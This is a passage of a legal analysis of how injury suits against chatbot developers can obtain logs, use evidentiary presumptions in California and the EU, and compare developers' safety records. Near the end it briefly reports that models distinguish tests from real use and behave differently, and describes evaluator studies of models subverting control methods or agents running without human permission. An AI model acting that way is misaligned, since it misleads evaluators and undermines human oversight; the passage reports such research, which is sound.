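In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copied text, along with parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the 88 million conversations as "recently discovered".

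On July 9, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say that Monaco's second deposition contradicted what the company had told the court. In September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and in May 2025 it said it would need to build a custom system to search a large set of logs. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had already run such searches, that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that it replaced millions of those they had picked for the sample. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

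The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs, find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying, and instruct the jury accordingly. OpenAI replied on August 14 that the plaintiffs had mischaracterized events and based their request on routine disclosure practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The request was apparently still undecided in early December.

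Families suing over injuries will have similar disputes if they ask for other users' conversations. A larger sample lets an expert find rarer dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 encourages someone to stop psychiatric medicine, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, while a sample of 100,000 should contain about one. A keyword search for the names of medicines would be less intrusive, but it would miss users who wrote only "the pills". An expert who wants to estimate a rate also needs a random sample, so replacing some of the logs could bias the estimate.

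Logs without names can show how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but another weakness in an injury case is that they usually don't show what happened to the people who received it.

### The Tumbler Ridge transcripts

Even after a developer hands over a log, it may ask the court to keep the log from the public. In the San Francisco suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI and Sam Altman asked to seal Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. U.S. District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of the request on December 3, 2026. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found no specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages.

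Corley set the release for December 8, with narrow redactions that the plaintiffs requested. Conversations containing practical advice on explosives and other weapons will stay sealed for now, and she gave the parties 14 days to meet about how to file them. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems was a central issue in the cases.

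OpenAI had also cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the British Columbia government opposed it.

Corley's answer to another of OpenAI's arguments may matter more in other suits. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers may disclose the contents of users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but she did not have to rule out that it could. If another court held that the Act does apply, developers would have a much better reason to refuse when a family asks for a stranger's conversations.

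### When nobody can explain the failure

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but an English court let him recover damages because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

In California, the court presumes negligence if the plaintiff shows that the accident is of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that the plaintiff's own voluntary act was not responsible. The presumption disappears once the defendant offers evidence of care, but jurors may still infer negligence.

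Many courts allow a similar inference that a product was defective. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a woman's suit over her Toyota's sudden acceleration go to a jury, even though her experts had not identified the software error that opened the throttle. The ruling is encouraging for plaintiffs who can't explain a model's internal calculations.

The inference is strongest when a properly designed product would almost never fail in that way. Suppose a defective chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain message 19% of the time and a well-designed one 3% of the time. One harmful answer has a likelihood ratio of 6.3 as evidence of a defect. A juror who initially thought the probability of a defect was 50% should raise it to 86%, but one who started at 10% should raise it to only 41%. The man's family would also struggle to meet the condition about voluntary acts, because he chose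 to stop his medicine.

### When the evidence is gone

Jurors may sometimes conclude that a missing record would have hurt the party that lost it. Section 413 of the California Evidence Code lets them consider a party's willful suppression of evidence, and state judges can also impose penalties. But in *Cedars-Sinai v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court refused to let people sue separately over evidence an opponent had destroyed.

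How much a deletion reveals depends on why it happened. If a developer erases every conversation 30 days after the user deletes it, it would have erased the disputed conversation whatever it contained. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the loss is not evidence of what the conversation contained. But if an employee erases a single log on the day a lawyer's letter arrives, the log was probably damaging.

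This is a good reason to require intent before jurors presume the worst. But under that rule, a developer can adopt a short retention period long before any lawsuit and leave the next family without a log. A duty to keep safety records would address this better than letting jurors infer the worst after the records are gone.

### When the developer broke a safety law

A plaintiff who can't show what a careful company would have done may instead be able to show that the defendant broke the law. Under section 669 of the California Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it protects. To rebut the presumption, the defendant must prove that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

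California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A family whose son killed himself after that date could invoke section 669 if the law covers the chatbot and its operator had no such protocol. The family in the medicine case probably could not, because the law does not require a protocol for advice about prescriptions.

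### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

Many EU countries have required very little disclosure of evidence, while England and Ireland have long required much more, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires every member state to let people injured by defective products obtain evidence from the defendant. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm.

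Under Article 9, the injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, can protect trade secrets, and can require a party to present evidence in an understandable form. The directive's introduction adds that defendants may have to create documents by compiling or classifying the evidence they have. American courts seldom require this. A family could ask for a table of how often a filter had been triggered. A defendant that shows it needs evidence can also request it, so the developer could ask for the man's medical records.

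Article 10 leaves the burden of proving defect, damage and causation on the injured person, but it creates five presumptions:

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | The developer withholds the user's log |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | It lacks logging that the law requires |
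| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | A home robot's arm swings wildly and hits its owner |
| The product was defective, and such harm is typical of the defect | Causation | A dosing app multiplies doses by ten, and a user overdoses |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Only the model's inner workings could connect a flaw to the harm |

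The last presumption matters most for AI. The directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a person suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make the case hard to prove. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission, had argued for easing the burden of proof after working through imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They also listed several proposals by other experts, including a complete reversal of the burden, which goes further than the directive does.

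A defendant can rebut any of the presumptions, but Article 10 doesn't specify how strong the defendant's evidence must be. The defendant can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the defendant controlled the product.

The benefit of a rule that accepts a "likely" defect will vary between countries. The rule is a large change for German judges, who traditionally require near certainty in civil cases. It may change little in Ireland, where the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not".

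The directive does not apply to products already on the market by December 9, 2026. But a product that is substantially modified, including through a software update, counts as a new product. An old chatbot could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update, and the parties will probably argue about which updates are substantial.

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A patient harmed by a hospital's careless use of a sound AI system must therefore rely on national law.

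### One injury under both systems

Suppose the man with bipolar disorder used a chatbot released in 2027, and his family has a single screenshot in which the chatbot praises him for stopping his medicine.

In San Francisco, the family could demand the full log during discovery. If the developer ignored a court order to produce it, the judge could fine the company and eventually treat the disputed facts as proved. In an EU country, the screenshot and his medical records would probably make the claim plausible. If the developer then withheld the log, the court would presume a defect, but the family would still have to establish that the defect caused the harm.

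If the developer had deleted the log on its normal schedule before anyone complained, a California jury would have no good reason to infer that the log would have hurt the developer's case. The EU presumption for withholding evidence probably wouldn't apply either, because a deleted log is no longer at the developer's disposal. The family could argue that the loss made proof excessively difficult, which is the basis for a separate EU presumption. The developer would reply that this second presumption is mainly for technical and scientific complexity.

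The systems differ most when the developer discloses everything and causation is still uncertain. In the earlier rerun example, the probability that the flaw led the man to stop his medicine was 46%, so the family loses in California. An EU court might presume causation because a relapse is a typical result of advice to stop such medicine. It might also presume causation if it finds that proof is excessively difficult and that a 46% chance makes the flaw a "likely" cause, since the directive does not define "likely". The developer could rebut either presumption with a message showing that the man had thrown the pills away before the chatbot replied.

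In Europe, the developer could also argue that the chatbot's advice is information, which the directive's introduction says is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot uses software to generate advice in response to each user, and the new directive explicitly covers AI systems. Still, a court will have to decide whether the family is complaining about the software or only about its words.

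California's risk-benefit test is more favorable to the family in one respect, because the developer must justify the design once the family proves that the design caused the harm, whether or not proof would have been difficult. But the family must first establish that the chatbot is a product, and it has no presumption to rely on in proving what the man would have done otherwise.

### England's presumption that computers work

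Until 1999, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless the party disputing its records produces evidence that it wasn't.

The Post Office scandal showed how unfair a trial can be when one side has no access to the evidence. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls at post office branches that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in the branches. The defendants could not easily prove that the software was at fault. Later, 555 people, most of whom had never been convicted, sued the Post Office over Horizon, and it resisted handing over a log of the software's known errors. Parliament overturned the convictions in England by statute in 2024.

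In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Its inquiry, which closed that April, covered only criminal cases, so a reform with the same scope would not affect civil suits against AI developers.

In such a suit, the presumption could help a developer prove that its records were accurate, such as a log showing that a helpline notice appeared on the user's screen at 2:14 a.m. The family would need some evidence of an error, which it might have to get from the developer. But the presumption would not help the developer prove that the chatbot's advice was safe, because a language model can give dangerous advice even when every computer involved is working as intended.

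## Whether a trial can compare safety practices across developers

Even a complete set of one developer's records does not show whether its competitors were more careful. Courts allow comparisons with other companies for limited purposes. Industry customs can help jurors decide what reasonable care required, and a competitor's product can prove that a safer design was feasible. When several companies contributed to one injury, jurors divide the fault among them.

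### Custom and the tugboats without radios

In March 1928, two tugboats towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio broadcasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners at the time did not supply one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand noted that a reliable receiver cost little and wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

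California's standard jury instruction on custom is similar. Jurors may consider what others in the field do, but that does not necessarily determine what a reasonable company would have done. Jurors have good reason to find a developer careless if it is the only major one that doesn't test long conversations before releasing a chatbot, but they can also decide that all developers should run such tests even if none currently do.

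How much an industry custom proves depends on how it arose. Five developers might each have tried ending conversations about suicide, found that users in crisis moved to a less careful app, and abandoned the practice. Their custom of not ending these conversations would be real evidence that ending them is a bad idea. It would be weak evidence if the developers had never tried ending them and were each waiting for the others to go first.

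Industry custom has a smaller role in strict liability, where jurors judge the product rather than the company's care. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a man whose pickup had gone off a mountain road objected to evidence that Toyota's competitors did not make electronic stability control standard on their pickups either. The California Supreme Court held that jurors may hear such evidence if it helps them weigh a design's risks and benefits, but not as proof that the manufacturer acted reasonably.

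The parties may also disagree about whose customs count. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who compared OpenAI with other nonprofits rather than with other AI developers. They asked him to assume that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it.

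That was a fair answer about a board's duties, but a family suing over a chatbot would need a witness who knows how developers test chatbots. If the family argues that a chatbot offering emotional support should meet the standards of a crisis hotline, the family would need a witness who has worked on a hotline.

Written policies are some evidence of custom among developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has compiled the elements that developers' safety policies share. However, those policies are commitments about severe risks, which may not include the suicide of a single user, and they do not prove that any developer does what it committed to do.

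### A rival's safeguard

A plaintiff can prove that a safeguard was feasible by showing that a competitor already used it, as one of the experts in *Benavides v. Tesla* did with General Motors' limits on where drivers could use its system. The competitor doesn't have to be safer overall. If a competitor's chatbot refused to discuss suicide methods in April 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim that such a refusal was impossible, even if that chatbot was more willing than OpenAI's to help hackers.

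The developer can still argue that the safeguard would not suit its own product. A chatbot for schoolchildren can refuse every question about overdoses, but the same rule would make a chatbot useless to nurses. An expert could test this argument by adding the competitor's rule to the defendant's model.

In federal court, a plaintiff may be able to use a competitor's later fix as evidence when the defendant's own is inadmissible. In *Pau v. Yosemite Park and Curry Co.* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that Rule 407 covers only a defendant's own measures, so the rule did not exclude evidence of a sign that the National Park Service had put up after a cyclist's death. If Google had strengthened its chatbot's safeguards in June 2025, a family suing OpenAI over a death that April could offer the change as evidence, but would have to show that the stronger safeguards were already feasible in April.

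### Dividing the fault

When jurors assign percentages of fault, as they did for Meta and YouTube, they are dividing responsibility for one person's harm. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart broke and fell on a customer's foot. The jury assigned 80% of the fault to the supermarket and 20% to the company that made the cart. Those percentages don't measure how safe either company was overall.

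The fault percentages can mislead even when both companies make the same kind of product. A woman might receive 6,000 replies from chatbot A and 1,000 from chatbot B before she becomes manic. If 1% of A's replies and 4% of B's are harmful, she gets 60 harmful replies from A and 40 from B. Jurors who divided the fault by counting those replies would assign 60% to A, although each of B's replies is four times as likely to be harmful.

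A verdict based on any of these comparisons does not rank developers by overall safety. Custom concerns a particular precaution, a competitor's design concerns a particular feature, and fault concerns a particular injury. To rank whole companies, jurors would have to weigh a higher risk of encouraging suicide against a lower risk of helping a hacker, and no injury claim requires that.

### xAI and Grok in Musk v. Altman

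Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Before the trial, Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about xAI's business practices, its February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, and Grok. In her March 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she found his involvement in xAI "highly relevant", particularly xAI's corporate structure and how much it competed with OpenAI. His credibility and financial incentives were directly at issue.

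But the judge would not let the case become a "mini-trial about xAI and the nuances of its articles of incorporation". She declined to exclude the testimony and exhibits attached to Musk's motion on the grounds he gave, and she did not rule separately on Grok.

Her approach makes sense given what the evidence was supposed to prove. Jurors could doubt Musk's motives for attacking a for-profit AI company because he ran one himself, whether or not his company was careful about safety. A finding that Grok was more dangerous than ChatGPT would not have helped them decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

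Little of Grok's safety record came up in the first week. Axios noted that nobody had yet mentioned its racist messages, nonconsensual sexual images of adults, or explicit images of children. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, did suggest that Grok's training material included racist and sexist content. Musk replied that reading such material doesn't necessarily make you racist or sexist. According to The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender*, Savitt also brought up a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Musk and xAI were fighting. Musk conceded that the profit motive was a safety problem "across the board", including at xAI.

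The judge made her own comparison while the jury was out of the room. When Musk's lawyer complained that it was ironic to keep the subject of extinction out of the trial, she replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", The Mendocino Voice reported.

Rosie Campbell, a witness for Musk, gave a more direct comparison. She had left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded her safety team, and she testified that the company had become more focused on products. Under cross-examination, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

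Campbell's concession deserves some weight because she was criticizing OpenAI at the time. But a judge in an injury suit would have good reason to exclude it. Under Federal Rule 701, witnesses who are not testifying as experts can give only opinions based on what they perceived, and Campbell was describing her experience at OpenAI, not at xAI.

### How the safer developer can report the worse score

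Lawyers in an injury suit would prefer test results to opinions, and developers publish many of them. But each developer usually chooses its own test. Suppose that two developers measure how often their chatbots give dangerous answers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on easy prompts | 1% | 2% |
| Failures on hard prompts | 10% | 12% |
| Share of hard prompts in its own test | 50% | 10% |
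| Failure rate it reports | 5.5% | 3% |
| Failure rate if half the prompts were hard | 5.5% | 7% |
| Failure rate if a tenth were hard | 1.9% | 3% |

Suppose developer A's chatbot fails on 1% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, while developer B's fails on 2% and 12%. If half of A's test prompts are hard but only a tenth of B's are, A reports a 5.5% failure rate and B reports 3%. A's chatbot is safer on both kinds of prompt, but its reported failure rate is almost twice B's because A chose a harder test. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Jurors who saw only the two reported figures would blame the wrong company, and a developer that expected this would have a reason to choose easier tests.

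In this example, A comes out ahead on any mix of prompts, provided both developers use the same one. But if A failed 14% of the hard prompts instead of 10%, it would be safer only when fewer than a third of the prompts were hard, and the experts would have to argue about which mix resembles real use. For a single plaintiff, the best choice is usually prompts from the kind of conversation he had.

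The sample also has to be large enough. If each chatbot were given 200 hard prompts, A would fail about 20 and B about 24, a difference that could easily be chance. An expert would need roughly 3,800 hard prompts for each chatbot to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between those failure rates.

Evaluators also count failures differently. In red teaming, they deliberately try to make a model misbehave and often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer come from success rates that are not comparable. One evaluator might try each attack once, while another tries it ten times and counts it as successful if any attempt works. If the attempts were independent, a model that fails 1% of the time would score 9.6% under the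 ten-try rule and look less safe than a model that fails 4% of the time but is scored under the one-try rule.

Even identical tests can produce misleading scores. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, cites research by Panfilov and colleagues on models that respond to a harmful request with an answer that only looks harmful. A model might give bomb-making instructions that don't work, and an automatic grader would record the reply as dangerous. The paper also quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. If one developer's model recognizes tests more often than another's, it may score better without treating users any more safely.

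### Rivals' secrets and the court's time

A plaintiff who wants more than published scores must subpoena records from a company that is not in the lawsuit, which Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45 allows. If the subpoena would reveal trade secrets, the judge may cancel it unless the plaintiff has a substantial need for the records and will reasonably compensate the company. A rival would especially dislike giving its test methods to OpenAI's lawyers and experts.

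The hearsay rule is another obstacle. A rival's system card is not OpenAI's own statement, so a family suing OpenAI would need an exception to the rule or a witness from the rival before jurors could accept the card's results as true.

Outside evaluators see evidence that the public doesn't, but they can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

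A study of several companies doesn't necessarily compare them. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would run without human knowledge or permission. METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies", and any company could have withdrawn without METR saying so. These terms may have persuaded companies to take part, but a lawyer could not fairly treat the report's lack of criticism of one company as proof that it was safer than another.

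Comparisons also take time. If each side spent a day on each of four rival developers, the trial would be eight days longer. *Musk v. Altman* had only 11 days of live testimony. A judge could reasonably exclude the comparisons under Rule 403 if the plaintiff needs to prove only that one safeguard was feasible.

### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives lawyers some documents to compare. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. The framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices, so it could help prove a custom.

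The law is much less useful for comparing harm to individual users. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company sets its own thresholds for action and can redact trade secrets. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but those reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's annual summaries will not identify the companies.

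A plaintiff may gain more by comparing a developer's conduct with its own safety framework than with a rival's. If the company promised to run a test before every release and skipped it once, jurors can see that it broke its promise without knowing how other developers test.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also concerns large-scale risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, mainly to the authorities rather than the public.

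California's companion chatbot law is closer to the ChatGPT suits. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. But a company with 50,000 referrals may have more users than one with 10,000, or a filter that is easier to trigger, so the counts alone don't show which company is more dangerous or more careful. To compare them, an expert would need to know how many of each company's users were in crisis and how many of those its filter missed.

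### Shared tests and safety grades

A shared benchmark removes some of these problems because every model gets the same kinds of prompts. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including suicide and self-harm. But its original version tested single prompts, so it could not measure whether a safeguard weakens over a long conversation.

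In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, including GPT-4o. The results are a better basis for comparison than two system cards, but the companies cautioned that they were not aiming for an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models better.

Other organizations grade companies instead of models. *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2025, gave OpenAI a C and xAI a D. The institute campaigns about the dangers of AI, and its grades also cover matters such as governance and openness. The grades are consistent with Campbell's opinion of the two companies, but they do not show that ChatGPT is less likely than Grok to worsen a user's delusions.

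*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores written policies against weighted criteria. One framework received 24% for monitoring risks and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance, and 50% on whether its testers tried as hard as real attackers would to draw out dangerous abilities. The detailed scores could help a lawyer find a gap in a policy. The total score is harder to use in court, because different weights could change the ranking and a good policy does not prove that the developer's practices are good.

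### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have been working inside two of the largest developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

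In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

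NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed the terms fell short of that promise.

Unequal access makes the results hard to compare, because evaluators who see more will usually find more. Suppose one company has 10 serious flaws and its evaluators find 60% of them, while another has 20 and its evaluators find 20%. The evaluators will report six flaws at the first company and four at the second, so the second will look safer even though it has twice as many. Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These explanations would help a judge detect this problem but not correct it.

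*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits that would be more useful to a court. It defines an audit as a rigorous assessment in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information check a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its safety claims. If auditors applied the same standards with the same access at every developer, their findings would be much easier to compare.

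Lawyers might still struggle to get those auditors to testify. Under Rule 45, a judge may cancel a subpoena that demands an opinion from an expert neither side hired, if the opinion comes from a study neither side requested and does not describe the events in dispute.

### A test run by the court's own expert

A court could get a better comparison by appointing its own expert to make one. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, the judge may choose the expert, with or without suggestions from the parties, and decide how the parties will share the cost. The expert must give both sides the findings, and either side can question the expert under oath and call its own experts in response.

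*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared ten models using public evidence and concluded that its method could describe differences but not establish what caused them. To establish causes, it recommended a "version-locked common protocol", in which everyone tests fixed versions in the same way. In a dispute over whether a rival handled suicidal users better, the court's expert could adapt the blind-graded rerun of a single conversation. She would send the same messages to the version of each company's chatbot that was in use when the injury happened, and report the results separately for each type of conversation.

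The expert could test a rival's public product without seeing its confidential records. Testing an old version is harder, because the rival may have retired the chatbot it offered in April 2025 and had no duty to preserve it for someone else's lawsuit.

Finding a neutral expert may also be difficult. METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with developers, and many other specialists have worked for developers or received funding from them. A judge could require candidates to disclose these ties and appoint a small panel of experts with different backgrounds.

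A 1993 Federal Judicial Center study found that only about one in five federal judges had ever appointed their own expert. The panel that reviewed the evidence on breast implants took about two years. Testing chatbots should be faster because the expert doesn't have to wait for people to become ill. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, one set of results could serve dozens of families, but the expense would be hard to justify for a single suit over an obviously dangerous reply.

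### Would regulators do better?

Regulators can require every company to take the same test and can repeat it each year. They can also consider the people a product helped, whom a jury may not hear about. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that jurors see the harm a design caused, while "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". Jurors in a chatbot case similarly hear about one user who died but may hear nothing about users the same chatbot persuaded to seek help.

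Even regulators have to limit their comparisons. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gives new cars star ratings based on standard crash tests, but tells buyers to compare frontal crash ratings only between vehicles of similar weight. A regulator rating chatbots would probably need separate ratings for different uses, and would have to change its tests often enough that developers could not train their models to pass them.

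Lawsuits can uncover dangers that regulators miss. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court noted that the Food and Drug Administration had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that injury suits help reveal unknown hazards. Lawyers for one family may read thousands of internal messages about a single safeguard, which a small agency overseeing a whole industry might never do.

Regulators are therefore better suited to ranking developers than juries are, since a jury is better suited to deciding whether one developer should have prevented one injury. California could help both by requiring developers to run a common test of how their systems handle long conversations about suicide and to publish the results for each version of a system. A family could use those results to show what was feasible, but jurors would still have to decide whether the whole industry should have done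 better, as Hand did about the tugs.
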